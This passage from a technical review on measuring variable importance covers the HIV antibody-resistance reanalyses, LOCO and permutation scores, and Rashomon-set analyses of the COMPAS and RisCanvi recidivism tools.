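Williamson and colleagues reanalysed the same viruses with sample splitting. Their outcome was whether the IC50 was below 1. For each group of inputs, they compared a model that used region and that group with a model that used region alone. Because they tested 13 groups, a group needed a p-value below 0.0038 to pass. Five groups passed when the researchers measured importance by AUC.

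| Group | p-value |
|---|---|
| CD4 binding sites | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| VRC01 binding sites | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Exposed surface sites | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sites important for attaching sugars | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The five findings are not independent. Of the 26 VRC01 binding sites in the data, 18 are also CD4 binding sites, so the similar p-values for these two groups are unsurprising.

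In a second analysis, the researchers measured what each group added to all the other inputs. Only the VRC01 binding sites reached statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.0006, and only with AUC as the measure. The outcome was also resistance rather than an IC50 below 1, so the change of comparison may not explain the whole difference in results.

This result also does not show that the other groups are redundant. With all the inputs, the AUC for resistance was 0.90 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.94). This implies a standard error of roughly 0.035 for the difference between two halves of the data, so removing a group would have to lower the AUC by nearly 0.1 for the group to pass.

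Classification accuracy is even less sensitive when one outcome is rare. If an amino acid triples the probability of resistance from 10% to 30%, the best guess is still that the virus is not resistant, so the amino acid has no importance for accuracy.

### What a nonzero score implies

The two HIV analyses test different kinds of association, and Ewald and colleagues work out which kind each importance measure can detect. In the table, "optimal" means that the models, including any refitted ones, have the lowest possible expected squared error or log loss. The scores are population values, without sampling error.

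| Measure | A nonzero score implies association with the response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | On its own | Given the response, the input is independent of the other inputs |
| Model with only this input, compared with a constant | On its own | Optimal models |
| Gain from adding the input to a chosen set | Given that set | Optimal models |
| LOCO | Given all other inputs | Optimal models |
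| Conditional permutation importance | Given all other inputs | None |

The comparison with region alone is of the third kind, so a nonzero importance implies that a group is associated with the outcome among viruses from the same region. The second HIV analysis is the same kind as LOCO.

Independent inputs are not enough for permutation importance. The two coins in the earlier example are independent, but once the response is known, each determines the other, which violates the condition in the table.

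Conditional permutation replaces $x_j$ with a draw that depends only on the other inputs. If the draw comes from the correct conditional distribution and $x_j$ is independent of the response given the other inputs, the replacement leaves the joint distribution of inputs and response unchanged. Every model, however poor, then has the same expected error as before.

With squared error, a score of zero does not rule out an association, because the input might affect only the spread of the response. Ewald and colleagues show that zero does rule out an association if the model is optimal for log loss, although permutation importance also requires independent inputs. For a yes-or-no response such as resistance, the average determines the whole distribution, so a true $R^2$ importance of zero also rules out an association given the other inputs.

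Very small scores are easy to mistake for zero. Ewald and colleagues simulated a response equal to $x_4 + x_5 + x_4x_5$ plus noise, where $x_4$ was a slightly noisy copy of $x_3$. They describe $x_5$ as the only input associated with the response given all the others, and report that LOCO and conditional permutation identified it correctly. But $x_3$ does not completely determine $x_4$, so $x_4$ is also associated with the response given the other inputs. Its exact importance is about 1% of $x_5$'s, too small to see in a chart of relative scores.

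### From association to treatment effects

The causal reading of permutation importance, which the opening section gave for a treatment that people either receive or do not, extends to treatments with several levels. Khan and colleagues call the permutation importance of the true average response $\mu$ their generalised metric. Let $X$ be a treatment, $Z$ the other inputs, and $Y_k$ the response a person would have at treatment level $k$. If $Z$ accounts for all confounding, then $\mu(k,z) = E[Y_k \mid Z=z]$. Replacing level $k$ with level $l$ therefore changes $\mu$ by the average effect of that switch among people with $Z = z$. If level $k$ occurs with probability $p_k$, the metric is

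$$\sum_{k\ne l} p_k\,p_l\,E\Big[\big(E[Y_k - Y_l \mid Z]\big)^2 \,\Big|\, X=k\Big].$$

For a continuous treatment, the sum becomes an average over random pairs of levels. Suppose three equally common doses raise everyone's response by 0, 1 and 3. The metric is then 28/9, or about 3.1, which is twice the variance of the three effects. It would be lower if almost everyone took the same dose, because it measures how much the treatment contributes to differences in this population, which depends on how common each dose is as well as how well the treatment works.

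The refitting score has a similar causal reading under the same assumptions. If people with $Z=z$ receive a treatment with probability $e(z)$ and its average effect on them is $c(z)$, the refitting score, which is the loss from leaving out the treatment, is $E[e(Z)(1-e(Z))\,c(Z)^2]$. Suppose the treatment raises everyone's response by 1 and patients fall into two groups of equal size. If half of each group receives the treatment, the refitting score is 0.25. If doctors treat 90% of one group and 10% of the other, the score drops to 0.09, because the group now predicts the treatment. Half the generalised metric is 0.25 in both cases.

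The generalised metric is therefore closer to the size of the effect, but it depends more on the few patients who received the treatment that was unusual for their group. If some groups never receive one of the treatments, the data contain no information about how they would respond to it, and the metric can't be interpreted causally.

In the HIV data, the main obstacle is ancestry, because related viruses share many mutations, only some of which may affect resistance. Magaret and colleagues controlled for region and, in a separate check, removed 76 viruses that closely resembled others. The models still predicted resistance about as well in cross-validation, which suggests that their accuracy did not depend on near-duplicates. This result does not show that any particular amino acid causes resistance. Laboratory experiments that change one amino acid at a time are better evidence of that,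 and Williamson and colleagues note that, in such experiments, some substitutions at the CD4 binding sites altered sensitivity to VRC01.

### The trained models or the best possible ones

LOCO is calculated almost the same way as the population score but can have a different target. In the original version by Lei and colleagues, which Ewald and colleagues describe, an analyst trains one model with $x_j$ and one without it on part of the data, then compares their errors on the rest. The resulting test or interval applies to those two trained models and does not require either to be close to the best possible function.

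The two targets can differ greatly. Suppose $y = x^2$ plus noise with variance 2, where $x$ is standard normal. The best function explains half of the variance, so $x$ has a population importance of 0.5. A linear regression fits a nearly flat line, so its LOCO score is close to zero. An interval around that score can be valid for the regressions with and without $x$ but not measure how useful $x$ could be.

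Some methods take an intermediate approach and measure how important an input is to a learning procedure, averaged over the training sets it might receive. Ewald and colleagues describe a version of permutation importance that retrains the model on many resampled data sets. The training sets overlap, so the scores vary less than they would with fresh data, and the method widens its intervals to compensate. For conditional permutation, an analyst can instead keep the model fixed and use a paired t-test to compare the observations' losses before and after the input's values are replaced.

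Retraining for every input can take a lot of computation. Minipatch ensembles reduce this computation by training many small models, each on a random subset of the observations and inputs. To predict observation $i$ without $x_j$, the analyst averages the predictions of the models trained without either. LOCO scores then require no further training, but they describe the ensemble rather than a single model trained on all the data.

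### Averaging models or averaging scores

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, doubt that modern models converge quickly enough for the population intervals to be valid. They write the error of a LOCO estimate, measured in units of prediction error, as

$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O(n^{-1/2}).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess risk of the full model, the amount by which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible, and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ is the excess risk of the model without $x_j$. The last term is sampling error. If the models converge slowly, the excess risks dominate, and an interval that reflects only sampling error is too narrow or centered in the wrong place.

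According to Paillard and colleagues, the error of a large neural network with $d$ inputs typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and random forests behave similarly. Even at that rate, halving the error with 20 inputs would take about 4 million times as many observations, compared with 16 times as many at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. Models can learn faster if the response depends on only a few combinations of inputs, but Paillard and colleagues think they are unlikely to reach the required rate. The HIV study had about 800 inputs and only about 300 viruses in each half of the data, so the implausible scores for the IC50 are not surprising.

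Combining several models can reduce this error, but it matters whether we average their predictions before scoring or average their scores afterward. Suppose one model's predictions are always 0.5 too high and another's are always 0.5 too low. The average of their predictions is right and has no excess risk. Each model alone has an excess risk of 0.25, so averaging their scores does not remove the error.

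For squared error, Paillard and colleagues conclude that scoring the average of $B$ models multiplies the error in importance by $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 0.55. Averaging does not reduce systematic error that the models share, so the formula assumes this error is equally large with and without $x_j$.

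Averaging can make a LOCO score less accurate, because the score's error is the difference between two models' excess risks. If both excess risks are 0.3, they cancel. If averaging lowers one to 0.1 and the other to 0.2, both models improve, but the score is wrong by 0.1.

In the experiments by Paillard and colleagues, however, averaging the models before scoring them was consistently better for LOCO. They used three test functions, including the Ishigami function, with 20 inputs and as much noise as signal. In one comparison, they trained neural networks on resampled versions of 512 observations and repeated the test with 100 random seeds. For all three functions, scoring the averaged network gave more accurate importance scores than averaging the networks' scores, and it separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better. SAGE values improved similarly. Conditional permutation hardly changed,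 because it evaluates the same model before and after replacing an input's values, so the excess risks cancel.

The researchers also predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, from blood proteins. They kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins with the strongest linear associations and trained ten boosted-tree models. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. Leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, scored high whether they averaged the models before scoring or scored each model and averaged the scores. Averaging the models first also gave clearer scores to two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors. When they averaged the scores instead, the error bars largely overlapped with zero.

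These error bars show the standard deviation over five folds, so they are not confidence intervals for population importance. The ten models' learning rates also ranged from 0.01 to 1, so some models were probably much worse than others, which would favour averaging the models first.

The Super Learner in the HIV studies already averages models before scoring them. Ewald and colleagues find this understandable when the theory requires an optimal model, but they worry about basing scientific conclusions on some of the most complex models available, which can contain almost unlimited interactions.

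## Recidivism scores: importance across equally accurate models

An importance score for a Super Learner applies only to the combined function. The models it combines may predict about equally well while relying on different inputs. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

The effect is a particular problem when the function of interest is secret. US courts use a risk score called COMPAS to help decide on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the calculation as proprietary, so outsiders can only fit their own models to scores that have become public. Several such models may fit equally well, and outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, works like COMPAS.

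### From one model to a set of models

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici start from model reliance, the ratio mentioned in the section on random forests:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}.$$

Here $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the expected loss of $f$, and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is its expected loss after an independent draw replaces the input, or a group of inputs at once. A reliance of 1 means scrambling the input leaves the loss unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means scrambling doubles it. The difference between the two losses would also work, but it depends on the units of the response.

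The analyst then chooses a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a margin $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is no more than the reference model's loss plus $\epsilon$. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest value of $MR(f)$ in that set to the highest.

If the upper limit is low, no accurate model in the class needs the input, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower limit is high, every accurate model in the class depends on it.

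Finding these limits requires searching a set of models that is usually infinite. For the lower limit, Fisher and colleagues pick a weight $\gamma$ and find the smallest value $h$ of $e_{\text{switch}} + \gamma e_{\text{orig}}$ over the whole class. If $h$ is not negative, every model with a loss of at most $c$ has a reliance of at least $h/c - \gamma$, and a binary search finds the $\gamma$ that gives the tightest bound. A similar search gives the upper limit. With squared error, both losses are quadratic in the coefficients of a linear or kernel model, so a computer can solve each step. Fisher and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem.

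### Two inputs with nearly the same information

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standard normal with a correlation of 0.98, and let the response be their average plus independent noise with variance 1. Three linear models predict the response almost equally well.

| Model | Squared error | Reliance on $x_1$ | Reliance on $x_2$ | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.01 | 2.96 | 1 | 2.96 |
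| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.98 |
| $x_2$ | 1.01 | 1 | 2.96 | 2.96 |

Among models whose error is within 1% of the lowest, the model class reliance of $x_1$ runs from about 1 to 3. An analyst who fitted only one of these models could have reported any value in that range. Reliance on the pair varies much less, from 2.8 to 3.2, because every accurate model must use at least one of the two inputs.

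Fisher and colleagues also define a version with conditional sampling, which ranges only from 1.00 to 1.04 in this example.

The range depends heavily on the margin. At 10%, the upper limit for $x_1$ rises to about 8.8, reached by a model close to $2.1x_1 - 1.1x_2$. This model predicts well only where the two inputs are nearly equal, so most of its reliance on $x_1$ comes from extrapolation. Limiting the coefficients' size would exclude this model, so the upper end of a range can depend on how strictly the analyst regularises the model class.

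### The Broward County study

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to public records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected. They kept 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian. The models predicted each defendant's COMPAS score for violent recidivism, not whether the defendant reoffended.

The researchers called age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony "admissible" inputs, and race and sex "inadmissible". They did not intend these labels as legal categories. They pointed out that prior convictions can partly stand in for race, because arrest rates differ between groups for reasons other than crime.

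The model class was kernel regression with a limit on the function's complexity. A training sample of 500 defendants determined the kernel, the limit and the reference model. The margin was 10% of the cross-validated error in that sample. The reliance scores were computed on data from the other 2,873 defendants.

| Measure | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
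| Error after refitting without the group, relative to the full model | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Race and sex may matter to some accurate models, even though refitting without them slightly improved the predictions on new defendants. The range allows for accurate models whose error would grow by as much as 56% if someone scrambled these two inputs.

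The lowest value for the admissible group, 1.77, is above the highest value for the other group, so every model in the set relied more on the admissible inputs. The bootstrap intervals overlap slightly, so this ordering is less certain beyond the sample. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play anything from no role to a modest one in COMPAS. They also warn that 3.61 is the highest reliance on the admissible inputs any model in their class can reach, however badly it predicts, so COMPAS could rely on those inputs more than the range suggests.

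### What the range implies about COMPAS

Applying conclusions about these models to COMPAS requires assuming that the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on each group of inputs as much as COMPAS relies on that group or on unmeasured proxies for it. Nobody can check this assumption without the COMPAS formula.

The assumption cannot hold literally, because COMPAS reproduces its own scores exactly, apart from data errors, so its original error is zero and its reliance ratio is undefined. A more sensible target is the average COMPAS score among people with the same five measured inputs. This average can depend on race even if the formula does not. For example, if the score includes answers about employment, and employment differs by race among people of the same age and criminal record, a model without those answers will use race in their place.

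Many of the score's inputs are missing from public records. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) lists the questionnaire items behind each part of the score. The violence score uses up to 26 items and two age variables. From public records, the researchers could compute eight of the nine items on past violence and three of the five on noncompliance, but none of the 12 on work and education.

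The choice of model class can also make a range wrong. In a simulation by Fisher and colleagues, the true function was curved but the class contained only linear models. The intervals covered the true reliance when the curvature was moderate but failed to when it was strong. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The method still worked under more curvature than an ordinary bootstrap of one fitted model did, but its intervals were two to four times as wide.

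Other researchers have explored different model classes on COMPAS data. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) enumerates every near-optimal tree and finds that counts of prior offences are very important to some of them. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) computes importance ranges over 2,003 sets of if-then rules. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) uses kernel models again, but for the general recidivism score, and looks for comparisons that hold in all the good models, such as one input mattering more than another. Such comparisons are more informative than a wide range, but they still cover only the chosen model class.

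### The dispute over age and race

ProPublica's 2016 report concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Part of the evidence was a logistic regression in which race helped predict a high score after controlling for age, sex and criminal history. Northpointe reanalysed the same data and rejected the conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* also argues that the report used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

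Rudin and colleagues made a more specific objection about age. The COMPAS guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum that includes age. If that is right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, because people with no criminal history and the least risky answers differ only in age. Instead, the lowest scores followed a curve, falling by about 0.2 points per year of age up to 22, by 0.07 from 22 to 35, and by 0.025 after 48. A regression that assumes a straight line in age leaves part of this curve unexplained, and its race coefficient can absorb that part because race and age are correlated.

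The researchers then subtracted their estimate of the age curve and predicted what was left of the violence score, with and without race.

| Method | Typical error without race | Typical error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.472 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.461 | 0.447 |

Leaving out race raised the squared error by 4% to 6%, which would be within a 10% margin. Rudin and colleagues conclude that an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses it. They suggest that any dependence on race is weak once age and criminal history are known.

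The same reasoning limits the conclusion of Rudin and colleagues. An accurate model without race does not prove that COMPAS does not use race or its proxies, because a model can use correlated inputs instead. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Northpointe called the formula in the guide an informal description and said transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues responded that the formula was an equation, and that a hidden transformation of age would confirm their finding. Northpointe also objected that the tests for a remaining effect of age had kept age at first arrest among the inputs. Rudin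 and colleagues said they had looked for a dependence on that variable and found none.

Another correction had more effect. The researchers had counted charges, but Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests. When the researchers switched to arrests, the relationship between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer. Their earlier impression that criminal history mattered little may therefore have come partly from measuring it wrongly.

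The two sides also disagreed about how many inputs COMPAS has. Critics often cite the 137 items on its questionnaire, but Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of them assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses up to 26 inputs but question why the company collects the rest. Northpointe added that every agency using the tool has full access to the scoring process, but the rejoinder points out that defendants do not.

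Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in ProPublica's data on reoffending within two years. The error matters more for studies that predict reoffending than for those that predict the COMPAS score. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object more broadly to using such data as a routine benchmark without considering how the criminal justice system produced them.

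### Decision-makers nobody can query

Judges and admissions officers pose a similar problem, because a researcher can see their past decisions but cannot ask what they would have decided for other combinations of inputs. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, replaces the decision-maker with the average decision given the inputs and measures how much squared error rises after shuffling one input.

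Vebman proves that the rise is zero only if the average decision does not depend on that input, given the others. For yes-or-no decisions, this is a fairness condition called conditional statistical parity, which requires that people who are alike in every legitimate respect have the same chance of a favourable decision, whatever their race or sex. The proof assumes that every shuffled combination can actually occur. Decisions that depend on race can also easily satisfy the condition if the "legitimate" inputs include close proxies for race, because these hide the dependence.

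A simulated admissions officer illustrates why reliance can differ from the coefficients. The officer admits an applicant if

$$-2x_1 + x_2 + x_3/5 \ge 2.2,$$

where $x_1$ codes race, $x_2$ codes sex and $x_3$ is a test score from 0 to 10. Race has twice the coefficient of sex. But an applicant gets in only with $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and a score of at least 6, so what matters is how often shuffling an input changes the outcome. This happens for about 18% of applicants with sex, 13% with race and 4% with the test score.

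In Vebman's version, only 83% of applicants report their result. If a fraction $p$ of the respondents with given inputs were admitted, the true fraction could be anywhere from $0.83p$ to $0.83p + 0.17$. Under these bounds, race and sex still matter more than the test score among respondents, but the bounds don't show whether race or sex matters more.

Vebman also studied how often US Supreme Court justices interrupt lawyers, using transcripts since 1982. The inputs were the lawyer's gender and experience, and whether the justice voted for the lawyer's side. Gender was the most important input for 11 of 21 justices, the vote for seven and experience for three. These rankings are fragile because many of the estimates were close together and some were negative, which is impossible for the true values. The fitted function came from a regression that gives less weight to extreme observations,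 so it may not match the average that the theorem concerns.

### Bounds that allow for hidden inputs

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, use Rashomon sets to deal with missing inputs directly. Let $g(x,u)$ be the true average response given the observed inputs $x$ and the hidden ones $u$. Fixing $u$ at one value leaves a function of $x$ alone, which they call a sub-model. If every sub-model belongs to the class and has a loss below some threshold, then the Rashomon set with that threshold contains all of them. The importance of $x_j$ to $g$ therefore lies in the interval

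$$\Big[\min_f \Phi_j(f) - \tau_j - \alpha,\ \ \max_f \Phi_j(f) + \tau_j + \alpha\Big],$$

with high probability, where $\Phi_j(f)$ is the estimated importance of $x_j$ to a model $f$ in the set. The term $\alpha$ allows for sampling error in the scores. The term $\tau_j$ allows for the possibility that people with different values of $u$ also have different distributions of $x$ and the response. The method enlarges the threshold as well, to allow for a finite sample.

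The analyst has to supply both $\tau_j$ and the original threshold, because the data do not determine them. The threshold must be high enough to include even the least accurate sub-model, which can make the set very large. Suppose a score is a function of $x$ plus an independent hidden part $u$. The best model without $u$ has error equal to the variance of $u$. The sub-model with $u$ fixed at two standard deviations above its mean has five times that error, so a 10% margin would be far too small to include it.

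Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four real data sets, including COMPAS records for 6,907 people. They split each data set in two and generated the responses in each half with a different decision tree, so the hidden input was which half a record belonged to. The intervals contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of trials, but in fewer than 80% without all the adjustments. Because they used the correct threshold and $\tau_j$, the tests confirm the theorem but do not show how well an analyst would choose those two values.

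Donnelly and colleagues also examined a credit data set in which an external risk score was important to every near-optimal tree. The best tree misclassified 29% of applicants. If the sub-models for some unmeasured input, such as income, could have error rates of up to 32%, the interval for the risk score's importance would include zero. An interval that includes zero allows for an input that could replace the score but doesn't show that one exists, so they go too far when they infer that more interpretable inputs could easily replace it.

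### How importance varies within the set

A range shows only the scores of the two most extreme models, so some researchers look at the whole distribution. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for a simulated problem with 1,000 observations and 1,000 correlated inputs, where each model may use only ten inputs. It reports how often each input appears in a pool of near-optimal models, along with the models' lowest, average and highest reliance on that input. The pool included plausible inputs that the best model left out.

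*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures how misleading the single best model can be. The researchers ranked inputs by how much removing each input raised the losses of the best trees. They compared rankings based on the best tree or the best 100 trees with a ranking based on 10,000. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

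| Data set | Best tree | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Banknote | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

On the bank data, the ranking from the best tree matched the ranking from the larger set slightly worse than a random ranking would. The ranking from a hundred trees matched it much better, which is encouraging because large sets take a lot of computation. But this comparison measures stability, and even a stable ranking from 10,000 trees can be wrong for the population.

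A distribution of importance scores also depends on how the analyst counts models. Many nearly identical trees that split on age would raise the average importance of age but would not change its range.

Equally accurate models can differ in their predictions for individual people as well as in how important each input is. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this for RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool from Catalonia, using a data set 17 times as large as the one used for the current version. The researchers search the Rashomon set for models that discriminate less between several groups at once. They also derive a lower limit on how consistently a set of classifiers treats the same person. This consistency matters because a prisoner's rating could depend on which of the equally accurate models the authorities adopt.
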